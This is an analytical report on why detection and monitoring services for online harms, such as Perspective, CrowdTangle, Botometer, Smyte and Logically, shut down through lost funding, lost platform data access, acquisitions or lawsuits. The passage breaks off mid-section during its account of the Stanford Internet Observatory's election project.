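The AI Incident Database is awkward to fund with grants because its editors will have new cases to add for as long as AI systems cause harm. A funder can pay for a new search feature and see the result, but reading and filing the next hundred reports produces nothing new to announce. The maintainers want sustaining funding, which would cover that routine work.

The maintainers have also begun to seek support from the database's heaviest users through the one-year early-access trial they announced in January 2026. Early access is useful only if new incidents keep arriving, so the maintainers evidently planned to keep updating the database through 2026. If the trial started on time, it ends in about a month. Its success will depend on whether partners value speed enough to support a database they could download later for free.

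### When the grant ends and the work doesn't

A typical research grant pays for a new method and a published paper. A detector becomes expensive to run at about the time the paper comes out, when the public starts sending it files and generators start to change. An academic who asks for money then is asking to maintain an existing tool, which is hard to present as research. Ősz and colleagues recommend that large funding bodies create a way to pay for maintaining important services.

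A private donor can pay for upkeep, but the sums are large. To fund TrueMedia's 2024 budget permanently from investment returns of 4% a year, Camp would have had to give about $67 million, more than 20 times what the organisation received that year. Few donors would tie up so much money in a tool that might be replaced by a better one in two years. Members' fees, which support some of the hotlines that deal with child abuse images, spread the cost among more payers.

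Not every tool should last, however. Etzioni set out to check media during one year's elections, and TrueMedia met that goal before it shut down. The team left behind its code and a test collection that researchers still use, and it didn't leave a detector online for people to trust as it became less accurate.

The reply is strongest where the need ends with the project, but elections recur, and scams and sexual deepfakes continue between them. A journalist who relied on TrueMedia had six days to find another tool, and Georgetown has yet to reopen the service to everyone. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, arranged a successor for its programme on detecting manipulated media. In March 2025, it signed an agreement with a nonprofit, the Digital Safety Research Institute, to continue the research, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). A public service is harder to hand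 over than research because the new owner must also pay the daily running costs.

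## What happens when a platform owns the tool or its data?

Large technology companies can afford to run a detection tool for decades, but they can also close it whenever their priorities change. On 31 December 2026, Google will shut down Perspective, a toxicity classifier it has offered free since 2017. Platforms also control the posts that outside tools need to examine. After Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, a university service that handled millions of queries a month about suspected bots stopped working.

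### Perspective

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built Perspective to help websites moderate comments. A site sent each comment through an API and got back a toxicity score between 0 and 1 in about a tenth of a second. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one likely to make people leave a discussion. Discourse, which makes forum software, offered a plugin that asked users to reconsider a high-scoring comment before posting it and could also flag comments for a moderator.

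At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it is closing the service because AI has advanced, demand for a standalone toxicity tool has fallen, and it wants to work on new problems. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or bigger quotas after February 2026, and it won't directly help users move to another tool. It published no usage figures with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how far demand has fallen.

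### How researchers came to depend on it

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that used or studied the service. In 83 of them, researchers tested it as a classifier or compared it with others. Another 61 used it to judge what language models wrote, 50 to measure abuse in online discussions, and 29 to remove abusive text from training data. The other 18 were critiques.

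Much of Perspective's appeal was that it was free. Jigsaw also raised quotas on request, so an academic with no budget could score millions of comments in any of 18 languages. RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, two influential tests of language models, used Perspective, so anyone who wanted results comparable with earlier ones had to use it too. Researchers had little reason to build a rival, especially as universities give less credit for maintaining shared tools than for publishing new findings.

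Users of Perspective, a free service, had no say over changes to it. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings that researchers give to a language model to test whether it continues them abusively. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored these openings with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, which implies that about 20,000 had been labelled toxic before.

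Jigsaw had retrained its classifier, Perspective, so the same sentences received different scores. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 language models in HELM's toxicity ranking. A researcher who compared an old model's original score with a new model's recent one might therefore have mistaken a change in Perspective for progress in the models.

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain its model, since slurs and coded language change. But it didn't publish version numbers or let users stay on an old version. It announced updates only in an online group, and said it couldn't announce all of them.

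The classifier had other faults that a user could easily miss. It processed only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

Dependence on Perspective made such errors harder to notice. Perspective flagged African-American English as toxic too often, so a company that used it to clean training data would remove more of that dialect. If the company then graded the finished model with Perspective, the score wouldn't show the loss. Closed competitors may have worse faults. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about the tool, including its own tests for bias.

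Before the shutdown, the researchers scored 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and released the results for 5.9 million texts. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets.

It will let researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same material, but it can't score new comments or recover the scores that earlier versions of Perspective gave. The researchers have asked Jigsaw to release its models and the instructions it gave the people who labelled its training data, or to hand the project to another group. Meta made a similar handover in 2022, when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons.

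### Can general language models replace it?

Discourse has been moving its Perspective users to general language models. Perspective applied the same definition of toxicity everywhere, but these models can follow a community's own rules, so a forum for cancer patients and one for young children can set different limits. Discourse includes the models in every hosting plan, and its staff describe them as "very cheap".

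The switch hasn't worked for everyone. One forum owner complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough and that Perspective was the only toxicity tool the forum had. A staff member replied that the model was several versions old and suggested the current one. The newer model may well be better, but the owner has to test it and keep testing as models change.

Hartmann and colleagues object that a general model can change without notice, just as Perspective did. OpenAI's free moderation service lets users request the latest model under a fixed name, so OpenAI can replace the model without users changing their programs. Downloadable models such as Llama Guard avoid this because researchers can keep a copy. But their results still depend on each user's written instructions, which researchers seldom record carefully. Hartmann and colleagues list requirements for a successor to Perspective,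 and say that no available classifier meets the two most basic ones, a fixed version and a clear account of what it measures.

How much this matters depends on the user. A moderator needs good decisions about today's comments and would welcome an unannounced improvement, but a researcher studying whether abuse has risen since 2020 needs the same measure throughout. Jigsaw's case for closing is therefore much stronger for publishers than for researchers, although Hartmann and colleagues didn't test how well the replacements perform.

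### CrowdTangle

Many groups that monitored Facebook and Instagram relied on CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that showed how many likes, comments and shares public posts received. A journalist could use it to see which false stories were spreading before an election. Meta shut it down on 14 August 2024 (Meta, *CrowdTangle*, 2024).

Meta had been winding the tool down for years. Most of the tool's team lost their jobs in 2021, according to Social Media Today, and Meta stopped accepting new users before announcing the closure in March 2024. OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024) reported that the European Commission and a bipartisan group of US lawmakers warned that closing it then was risky, because researchers used it to find security threats and misinformation around elections.

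Meta said it wanted to concentrate on a newer product, the Meta Content Library, designed to help it meet new legal requirements. The company had also long argued that CrowdTangle's data could be incomplete or misleading, according to Nieman Lab. That criticism has some merit, because a post that attracts many angry comments hasn't necessarily reached the most people. This is a reason to add figures on views, but it doesn't explain why existing users had to lose the old tool.

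In a May 2024 survey, 32 of 36 respondents said the closure of CrowdTangle would affect their work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown*. Heavy users were probably the most likely to answer.

Some of CrowdTangle's users could not get access to Meta's Content Library. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Meta accepted applications only from people at universities or nonprofit research bodies, which left out most commercial newsrooms. The library's Facebook data covered pages, groups and events, but included personal profiles only if they were verified or had at least 25,000 followers.

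In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) measured what Meta's library and TikTok's research API leave out. They had accounts scroll through Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded every post that appeared, and then looked for the same posts through the official research tools. Follower limits alone excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts had become inaccessible, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts.

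A monitoring group that relies on these tools will undercount harm, because harmful posts are among the most likely to be missing. The tools also omit many of the platforms' own labels, including those that mark content as AI-generated, so researchers can't use them to check how often a platform labels the deepfakes it shows people.

### X and Botometer

In February 2023, Twitter, now X, announced that it would end academics' free access to about 10 million posts a month. In March, researchers faced a price of $42,000 a month, according to *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* (Stokel-Walker, 2023). Researchers had published more than 17,500 papers using the platform's data since 2020. By November, they had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies, according to a survey reported by The Japan Times (2023).

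Botometer, run by Indiana University, estimated how likely a Twitter account was to be a bot. When a user entered an account name, the service fetched the account's recent activity and network from Twitter, measured about a thousand features, such as when the account posted and whom it interacted with, and returned a score between 0 and 1. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) reports from Botometer's logs that it answered about 251 million queries between September 2020 and June 2023. Most came from researchers and developers checking long lists of accounts, but about 1.2 million came from individuals.

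Those individual checks reached a record of 79,621 in January 2023, or about 2,570 a day. They fell to roughly 520 a day in June as Twitter tightened access, and had stopped by early July. They stopped because Botometer could no longer fetch the data it needed to calculate a score, not because people had suddenly lost interest in bots.

The lab would have struggled to pay for access. Indiana University's *Botometer V4* says that grants and volunteers supported the work and that users' fees covered only a "very tiny fraction" of the costs. Shannon Jankowski of PEN America, a writers' group, warned in May 2023 that the new prices also threatened Hoaxy and Bot Sentinel, according to the First Amendment Coalition.

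The university brought the service back in 2024 as Botometer X, which gives only scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. *Botometer X Python API*, a guide from the university's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), calls this "archival mode". Someone studying an old election can still use Botometer X, but it has no score for an account opened last year. Its score for an older account may be wrong if somebody has since bought and automated it.

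X has made smaller amounts of data cheaper. In April 2026 it replaced flat plans of $200 and $5,000 with charges for each item a customer reads, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026). But without a business plan, these customers can read only three million posts a month, less than a third of what academics once got free. If a revived Botometer read 100 posts for each check, it could run 30,000 checks a month under that limit, fewer than half the number that individuals made in January 2023.

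A platform can also weaken a detector without cutting off its access. In 2019 Twitter stopped sharing whether an account had location features switched on, according to *Social Bots* (2023). The change was meant to protect privacy, but it also took away a useful clue for spotting bots.

Without current posts, researchers also can't check whether a detector still works. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) describes research on X as limited to old datasets. As with deepfake detectors, a good score on old data doesn't show that a bot detector can catch the latest bots.

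### What EU law has restored

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms, those that at least 10% of the EU population visit each month, to give researchers access to data. Researchers can request public data, such as posts and like counts, or internal data, such as the results of a platform's own experiments. In both cases they must be studying "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to elections.

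At least one group has used the law to get public data from X. In November 2025, Democracy Reporting International asked for access from 1 January to 30 June 2026 to study risks around Hungary's parliamentary elections. X refused on 12 December, and the group sued five days later (judgment of Berlin Regional Court II, 2026). On 17 February, after the group had lost almost seven weeks of the six months it had asked for, the Berlin court ordered X to provide the data through its API, without quotas, until 30 June (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*).

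The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has pushed for wider access for researchers. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures over researchers' access. On 16 July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised eligible researchers free access and faster decisions on their applications. It also agreed to drop its contractual ban on scraping, the automated collection of public posts from its website.

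X has until mid-January 2027 to do all this, and the outcome is uncertain. A board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X could still use technical barriers to stop scraping, and that it promises "appropriate volumes" of data without specifying an amount. Musk is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has said it will support him, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

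Progress on internal data has been slower. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. By mid-September 2026 regulators hadn't approved any requests, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by the data-access specialist Katrin Weller.

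Platforms argue that the data is sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. The concern has some basis, because a large file of posts can expose people who never expected to be studied. But Bekavac and Palmieri note that X was selling equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. If a paying company can have the data, privacy is a poor reason to refuse it to researchers, though it is a reason to set conditions on their access.

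Even full compliance with the DSA wouldn't bring back Botometer as it was. The DSA helps researchers whose projects meet its conditions, whereas Botometer let anyone check an account that had just replied to them. The law also doesn't apply outside the EU. Boutopoulou (2026) argues in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that British researchers need better access to find out whether new protections for teenagers work.

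### Platforms' own safety systems

Platforms have also cut safety work inside their own companies. After buying Twitter, Musk confirmed that a global team working against election disinformation was gone, saying it had been "undermining election integrity", according to POLITICO's *Musk ousts X team curbing election disinformation*. Two days earlier, the EU's digital chief had said X had the most falsehoods of any platform. Hartmann and colleagues cite reports that since 2024 platforms have employed fewer moderators, dismantled trust and safety teams and loosened their content rules, but they give no figures for the jobs lost.

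Whether a system survives such cuts depends partly on what closing it would cost the company. If S is the yearly saving from closing it, Δp the increase in the yearly chance of a fine, L the size of the fine, and B the income that the system protects, the company has a financial reason to keep it when:

Δp × L + B > S

Suppose a platform with a turnover of €10 billion could save €20 million a year by closing its scam-detection team, without losing any income. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), or €600 million for this platform. If closing the team raised the yearly chance of the maximum fine by five percentage points, the expected cost would be €30 million a year, and the platform would do better to keep the team. If the chance rose by only one point, the expected cost would be €6 million, and closing the team would save money.

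Meta's choices fit this pattern. It closed CrowdTangle, which no law required it to offer, and kept the Content Library, which helps it meet its legal duties. Legal pressure also affects smaller features. In November 2026, Meta avoided an EU fine by agreeing to let users report illegal content in two clicks, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Companies may keep a system that no law requires if it has commercial value. A platform full of spam or child abuse images would lose users and advertisers, so its owner has a reason to filter them out. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, for example, has lasted as a company-owned tool, and some companies kept scanning messages for abuse images even when the legal basis for doing so was unclear.

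The commercial case for toxicity filters is weaker. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there and the number of adverts they saw. A company funded by advertising may therefore lose income when it filters insults well.

Scam adverts create a similar conflict, because the scammers pay the platform. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from these adverts (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Some of them use AI-generated likenesses of public figures to promote false investments. According to the Commission, millions of deceptive adverts have appeared billions of times in the EU, and the risk stayed largely unchanged across Meta's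 first four yearly risk reports. The Commission wants Meta to detect scams more effectively and give its human reviewers enough training and resources.

Meta can still contest these findings. The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024, so even a preliminary conclusion took more than two and a half years. A manager setting this year's budget may give little weight to a fine that could come several years later.

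A legal duty can also keep a system formally in place while its quality falls. The DSA requires large platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. Bekavac and Palmieri say that auditors have mostly checked whether procedures exist. In the first round of audits, only the report on X was critical, and X then hired a different auditor.

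## What happens when the maker is bought or runs out of customers?

A company that sells detection software has income that free tools lack, but its customers can still lose the service suddenly if the company is bought. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, which protected dozens of other companies from spam and abuse, and cut those companies off the same day. A maker that stays independent can still run out of customers. The fact-checking company Logically, one of Britain's largest, went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, in 2025 after losing its contracts with Meta and TikTok.

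### Why a buyer closes a working product

A large platform often buys a small safety company for its engineers and its code. It also takes on the company's outside customers, who need support staff, contracts and data-protection work. Their fees may have kept the startup in business, but they make little difference to a platform with billions in revenue.

Closing a profitable product can make financial sense for the company that buys it. Suppose a startup earns $3 million a year from outside customers and spends $2 million serving them. A platform buys it and calculates that the startup's engineers could cut the platform's $40 million annual moderation bill by 5%. That would save $2 million a year, twice the profit from the outside customers. If the engineers can't do both jobs, those customers lose the service.

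Competition gives the buyer another reason to close the service. A safety company's customers are often platforms, and some compete with the buyer for users. The buyer gains little by keeping a rival free of spam. The rival may also not want to send its users' messages to a competitor for checking, so it might leave even if the buyer kept the service open.

### Smyte

Former Google and Facebook engineers created Smyte, a San Francisco company that sold software against spam, abuse and fraud. The software used machine learning, and customers could adapt it to their own rules on harassment, according to The Daily Swig's *Anti-abuse services said to have been terminated with no warning*. Smyte's customers included the fundraising sites Indiegogo and GoFundMe, the video app Musical.ly, and npm, a registry where programmers publish packages of JavaScript code.

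Twitter announced its purchase of Smyte on 21 June 2018. That day npm's co-founder, Laurie Voss, wrote that npm had learned of the sale at 6am and lost access to Smyte's API 30 minutes later, 9to5Mac (2018) reported. People could no longer publish packages or register as users on npm. Presumably npm's systems waited for a response from Smyte before accepting anything new. A site can avoid such an outage by accepting everything when the checker doesn't respond, but that also lets in spam.

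Some customers had multi-year contracts. A contract may entitle a customer to compensation, but it can't keep a website protected once the API shuts down.

Twitter said the problem was Smyte's data collection. In an internal email that he then shared publicly, Twitter's head of engineering, Mike Montano, wrote that Twitter "couldn't operate their business and continue collecting data from their customers" while meeting Twitter's standards. Shnidman, in *Smyte Leaves Customers in the Lurch*, says many commenters took this as a hint that Smyte didn't comply with the GDPR, the EU data-protection law that had taken effect less than a month earlier. They were guessing, but a legal problem of this kind would explain why Twitter wanted the data collection to stop at once.

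The problem doesn't explain the lack of warning, because Twitter found it during due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before completing a purchase. Twitter could have made a notice period a condition of the deal. It later admitted it could have done better in notifying customers.

Twitter phoned Smyte's customers to match them with other providers, and Sift Science, a competitor, advertised to them directly. But a customer that had adapted Smyte to its own rules had to set up a new system while its site was unprotected.

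### Sentropy and Fakespot

Discord, a chat platform that then had about 150 million monthly users, gave Sentropy's business customers much longer. Sentropy made AI tools against online harassment and had emerged in the summer of 2020 with $13 million in funding, according to Technology Magazine's *Discord buys Sentropy to fight against hate and abuse online*. It sold businesses two products, Detect and Defend, which gave them a detection API and a browser interface, and had a third, Protect, for individuals.

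Sentropy announced the sale in mid-July 2021. It had already switched off Protect on 1 July, and it kept Detect and Defend running until 30 September (Francis, 2021, *Discord snaps up anti-harassment AI developer Sentropy*). Business customers therefore had about 11 weeks to find a replacement, and Sentropy promised to help them during the change.

Sentropy's chief executive, John Redgrave, said the team would focus on Discord's own safety systems. He also hoped to help Discord share its tools and methods with the rest of the internet, according to Barreiro in *Discord buys Sentropy, which makes AI tools to fight harassment*. Because he offered no product or date, customers couldn't build a moderation system on that hope.

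Mozilla had a different motive when it bought Fakespot in 2023. Fakespot was a browser extension that analysed whether a product's online reviews were genuine, and Mozilla wanted to offer it to the public. Mozilla built it into its Firefox browser as Review Checker. At the time of the purchase, Fakespot had raised $7 million and had 13 staff, according to an article by Bryson Thill quoted in *Fakespot Shuts Down* (2025).

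Two years later Mozilla closed both versions. It said in *Investing in what moves the internet forward* (2025) that the idea behind Fakespot had been popular but "didn't fit a model we could sustain", and that it wanted to concentrate on Firefox. In the same notice, Mozilla said it was closing Pocket, an app for saving articles, and promised refunds to annual subscribers. It didn't mention refunds for Fakespot, which suggests that few if any Fakespot users were paying.

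Mozilla also shut down its Deepfake Detector on 26 June 2025, as Neowin's *Mozilla shuts down even more Firefox services you might still be using* (2025) reported. Despite its name, this extension checked whether a person or a chatbot had written a text, using Mozilla's own detection engine together with open-source models such as ZipPy. Mozilla had now shut down two tools against fakery within a week, one for shoppers and one for readers.

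| Service | Buyer | Public notice | Service ended | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyte | Twitter | 21 June 2018 | 21 June 2018 | 30 minutes, for npm |
| Sentropy Protect | Discord | 14 July 2021 | 1 July 2021 | None after the announcement |
| Sentropy Detect and Defend | Discord | 14 July 2021 | 30 September 2021 | 78 days |
| Firefox Review Checker | Mozilla | 22 May 2025 | 10 June 2025 | 19 days |
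| Fakespot | Mozilla | 22 May 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 40 days |

The effect on users depended on the notice they got and what they used the service for. Shoppers who lost Fakespot could still read the reviews and judge for themselves, but a company that had connected Smyte to its registration page needed engineers to remove it.

Twitter and Discord had their own abuse problems and put the teams they bought to work on them. Mozilla had no such use for Fakespot, so Fakespot's product lasted as long as Mozilla was willing to fund a free service. Either way, the people who depended on the tool had no say in the sale.

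### Buyers that want the customers

Some buyers purchase a safety company to sell its product. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. Both buyers sell security software to other businesses, and the firms they bought make tools that protect AI systems, for example by detecting text that tries to trick a chatbot into ignoring its instructions. Both have a much stronger reason than Twitter had to keep outside customers, because selling to such customers is their whole business.

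That reason applies more to paid products than to free ones. Protect AI also published open-source tools such as LLM Guard, which screens a language model's inputs and outputs. An owner can keep improving the paid product and leave the free code as it is. The old code still runs but may miss newer attacks, so users need to check the date of the latest release as well as whether the code is available.

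A seller can sometimes choose a buyer with different motives, as when Cove, a maker of moderation software, went to a nonprofit. But a startup's investors usually want the highest price, and the highest bidder may be a platform that needs the startup's engineers.

### How Logically lost its customers

Lyric Jain founded Logically in 2017. The company combined human fact-checkers with software that looked for false claims, and raised almost £30 million from investors. In 2021 it announced partnerships to check facts in the UK for TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, according to BusinessCloud. It told the International Fact-Checking Network (2022), which accredits fact-checkers, that by September 2022 it had more than 187 staff in India, the US, the UK and the rest of Europe.

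The British government was also a customer. Its culture department paid Logically £361,200 to monitor online disinformation between August 2021 and February 2022, according to Contracts Finder (2021), the government's register of contracts. A second contract, listed at £503,392.50 (Contracts Finder, 2022), ran for nine months from July 2022. The health department hired the company to watch for threats against people involved in the Covid vaccine rollout. That contract was initially for one year, with a possible extension, according to Civil Service World's *DHSC buys £700k software to monitor death threats against ‘high-profile individuals’*.

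These sums were small for a company of Logically's size. The nine-month contract was worth about £56,000 a month, or £300 for each of the 187 staff. Logically had other public and private contracts, including the multi-million-pound ones with the platforms, and it would have struggled to replace those with government work on this scale.

Logically laid off dozens of people early in 2025. A spokesperson told Sifted that the company was becoming "a more product-led business" and had decided to streamline its operations. Administrators took over on 27 June, according to the official notice in The Gazette, *Appointment of Administrators* (2025).

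People close to the events gave different explanations:

- The Times reported that Logically struggled after it lost its Facebook and TikTok contracts. Sifted's *Fact-checker Logically files for administration after losing TikTok and Meta contracts* (2025) linked those losses to a political backlash against work on misinformation.
- The platforms' stated reason was "commercial", according to earlier reporting in The Times that UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025) cites.
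- An unnamed source told the Times of India that "fact-checking with platforms was not an attractive business" and that Logically was already winding it down to concentrate on companies and governments.

Meta's change of policy in the United States doesn't fully explain why it dropped Logically. Politics clearly affected the market: Meta announced in 2025 that it would drop independent fact-checkers in the United States, and Mark Zuckerberg called them "too politically biased". But the partnerships Logically announced in 2021 were British, and Meta kept paying fact-checkers in other countries throughout 2025.

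The unnamed source's account fits Logically's change of direction, since the company's website had already begun to describe a service that warns organisations of risks. The account also makes the surviving business look healthier. If Logically was leaving fact-checking by choice, it left before its new customers could cover its costs. Most likely, the company spent years hiring staff with money from platforms, then lost that money faster than it could replace it or cut jobs.

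### What the buyer of Logically kept

Logically's assets went to Kreatur Ltd, a company run by Ashwin Kumaraswamy, a former Logically director and early investor. It was a "pre-pack" sale, in which the parties agree the deal before the administrators are appointed and complete it soon afterwards. Otherwise, the business could lose customers and staff while the administrators look for a buyer.

Kreatur bought Logically's technology, brand and other key assets, and said the deal ensured "continuity for all customers". UKTN and BusinessCloud reported that the deal preserved more than 50 full-time jobs, while Sifted reported more than 40. By either count, Logically kept less than a third of the staff it had in 2022.

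So Logically's remaining customers apparently kept their service through an insolvency, while Smyte's lost theirs after a successful sale. The main evidence about Logically is Kreatur's own statement, and Kreatur had every reason to reassure customers. But it also had a reason to continue the service. It didn't run a social network that needed protecting, so most of the value of what it had bought lay in paying customers.

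However, the new owner's customers want different work. After the sale, Logically's *Our Latest Resources* listed a September 2025 article on an Indian stock-market rule about verifying rumours. Earlier entries included investigations of foreign influence in Ghana's 2024 election and of Russian activity in Africa. The company might still do such investigations for clients, but a client that pays for a warning about its own reputation has little reason to publish it, whereas a fact-check on Facebook reached anyone who saw the post.

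Many other fact-checkers depend on the same few payers. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports that, of 141 organisations surveyed in 71 countries, 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis and only 22.6% as sustainable. Most (62%) had gained audience in 2025, so their problem wasn't a lack of readers.

Meta's programme supplied an average of 34.3% of fact-checkers' revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% in 2024, and TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). These figures are best taken as a guide to the direction of change, because the 2024 averages for Meta, TikTok and grants add up to 102.7% and so can't all be shares of the same total. Grants are now the largest source, at 46.2%, which exposes fact-checkers to the fixed terms and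 sudden cancellations that ended several American university projects.

### Who pays for deepfake detection

Banks, call centres and companies that check identities have a direct financial reason to buy deepfake detection. A criminal can use a cloned voice to phone a bank and ask it to move a customer's money, or a fake face to pass a video check and open an account in somebody else's name. McConvey (2026), in *Why deepfake detection is becoming trust infrastructure*, attributes the growth of detection to this kind of identity fraud.

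A bank can work out roughly what a detector is worth. Let q be the share of calls that use a fake voice, t the share of those that the detector catches, and L the bank's average loss when one succeeds. Let c be the price of checking a call, a the share of all calls that the detector flags, and r the cost of following up a flag. The detector pays for itself when:

q × t × L > c + a × r

In an invented example, one call in 10,000 is fake, the detector catches 70% of the fakes, and each successful fraud costs the bank £5,000. The detector then prevents an average of 35p in fraud losses per call. Each check costs 5p, and the detector flags one call in 200, which the bank spends £10 following up. The total cost is therefore 10p a call, so the bank should buy the detector even though it misses three fakes in ten. If only one call in 50,000 were fake, the detector would prevent only 7p in losses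 per call, and the bank would do better without it.

Investors expect more companies to reach the point where detection pays. Modulate, which analyses speech, raised $25 million in 2026 (Singal, 2026, *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B*). That is about nine times TrueMedia.org's 2024 budget.

The 5.5 billion in Singal's headline is a forecast of yearly checks by 2028. It is a poor guide to the industry's revenue, which would be $55 million a year at one cent a check and $550 million at ten cents. The forecast is also weak evidence of demand, because companies that sell detection and the trade publications that cover them benefit when people expect rapid growth.

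An investment round reflects what investors hope customers will pay later, so it doesn't prove lasting demand either. Logically raised more than Modulate did in its latest round and still failed, and Sentropy was sold about a year after its public launch. Startup investors normally plan to sell their stakes, often by selling the whole company, so a well-funded detection company may end up with a buyer that doesn't want its customers.

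### Will the market supply these defences?

The case for leaving detection to the market is strongest where the victims of a harm can pay to prevent it. Companies compete for such customers, as Sift Science did within days of Smyte's closure, so a bank that loses one supplier will probably find another. Regular payments from customers also fund the retraining that detectors need.

By contrast, a woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself online already knows it is fake. A detector's result might help her convince an employer that the image is fake, but she needs platforms to remove it and stop people from posting it again. The platforms would have to buy and run the software for that, even though she is the one harmed.

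Newsrooms are weak customers, even though they need to know whether a video is real. They may check only a few videos on most days and hundreds during an election or a war. A mistake damages their reputation, but that damage is hard to compare with a subscription fee. Much of the benefit of a correct report also goes to people who never pay the newsroom. Shoppers are even weaker customers, because a fake review typically costs each of them only the price of one disappointing purchase.

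Spending by banks can, in principle, help these other groups. Once a vendor's paying customers have covered its fixed costs, it can give a newsroom access for little more than the cost of computing. TrueMedia benefited from this when companies let it use their detectors. But such access depends on the vendor's goodwill. Vendors also develop detectors for the fakes their paying customers encounter, and a detector trained on phone calls or identity checks may do badly on a compressed video with music over it.

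Even financial fraud doesn't always have a victim willing to pay for a detector. In the formula above, L is the bank's loss, and a bank that can leave the loss with its customer has much less reason to buy one. So a scam that creates a market for detectors in countries where banks must refund victims can create hardly any where they don't have to.

Governments can create demand for tools against other harms in the same way, by making the company that can prevent a harm bear some of its cost. Ofcom's recommendation on intimate images gave platforms a reason to use hash matching that victims, as customers, could never have given them. The platforms still choose which system to install, so suppliers can compete on price and quality.

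## How do lawsuits and official investigations end monitoring work?

Lawsuits and official investigations can close a monitoring group even when no court finds that it did anything wrong. In the United States, even the winner of a lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, and a case can last for years. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university team that tracked the abuse of social media, had lost its leaders and given up election research by June 2024. Two years later, a judge dismissed the main lawsuit against its staff because the people suing couldn't connect their losses to its work.

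### The Observatory and its election project

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, founded the Observatory in June 2019. Its staff studied influence campaigns, online child exploitation and, later, generative AI. Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Hewlett Foundation paid its running costs.

The lawsuits were about the Election Integrity Partnership, a project that tracked false claims about voting in the 2020 US election. The Observatory ran it with the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington, the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, and the social media analysis company Graphika. According to the *EIP Final Report*, the partners looked for misleading claims about voting procedures, attempts to put people off voting, encouragement of fraud, and unsupported claims that the result was illegitimate. They left out rumours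 about the candidates.

The project's 120 analysts, many of them students, opened a case file, called a ticket, for each rumour. A junior analyst archived the post, looked for an outside fact-check and closed the ticket if the rumour was out of scope. Senior analysts then traced where the rumour had started and how far it had spread. If a post seemed to break a platform's published rules, an analyst or manager added that platform's representative to the ticket, and the platform decided what to do.

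On 13 October 2020, for example, a civil-society group sent in a Facebook post containing well-meant but misleading voting advice. An analyst found that people had copied the text onto other platforms. A more senior colleague tagged Facebook and Twitter, and a manager alerted a nonprofit that works with election officials.

The analysts found an outside fact-check for only about 42% of the tickets in scope. Often nobody had checked the claim yet, or it couldn't be checked. Some tickets concerned threats of violence, which a fact-checker can't rate true or false.

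In all, the project flagged 4,784 web addresses to platforms, according to Stanford University's *Stanford files amicus brief in Murthy v. Missouri*. The platforms acted on 35% of them, or about 1,700, usually by adding a label that pointed to an official source. They did nothing about the rest.

### The critics' case

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so the critics had to show that officials were behind the flagging. America First Legal (2023), a conservative legal group then led by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, alleged that the researchers had conspired with the government to censor millions of Americans. It said they had tracked almost 22 million tweets "for possible censorship".

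Weingarten (2023) set out the evidence in more detail for the news site RealClearInvestigations, using records that Stanford had given to a House committee. They covered nearly 400 of the project's 639 tickets:

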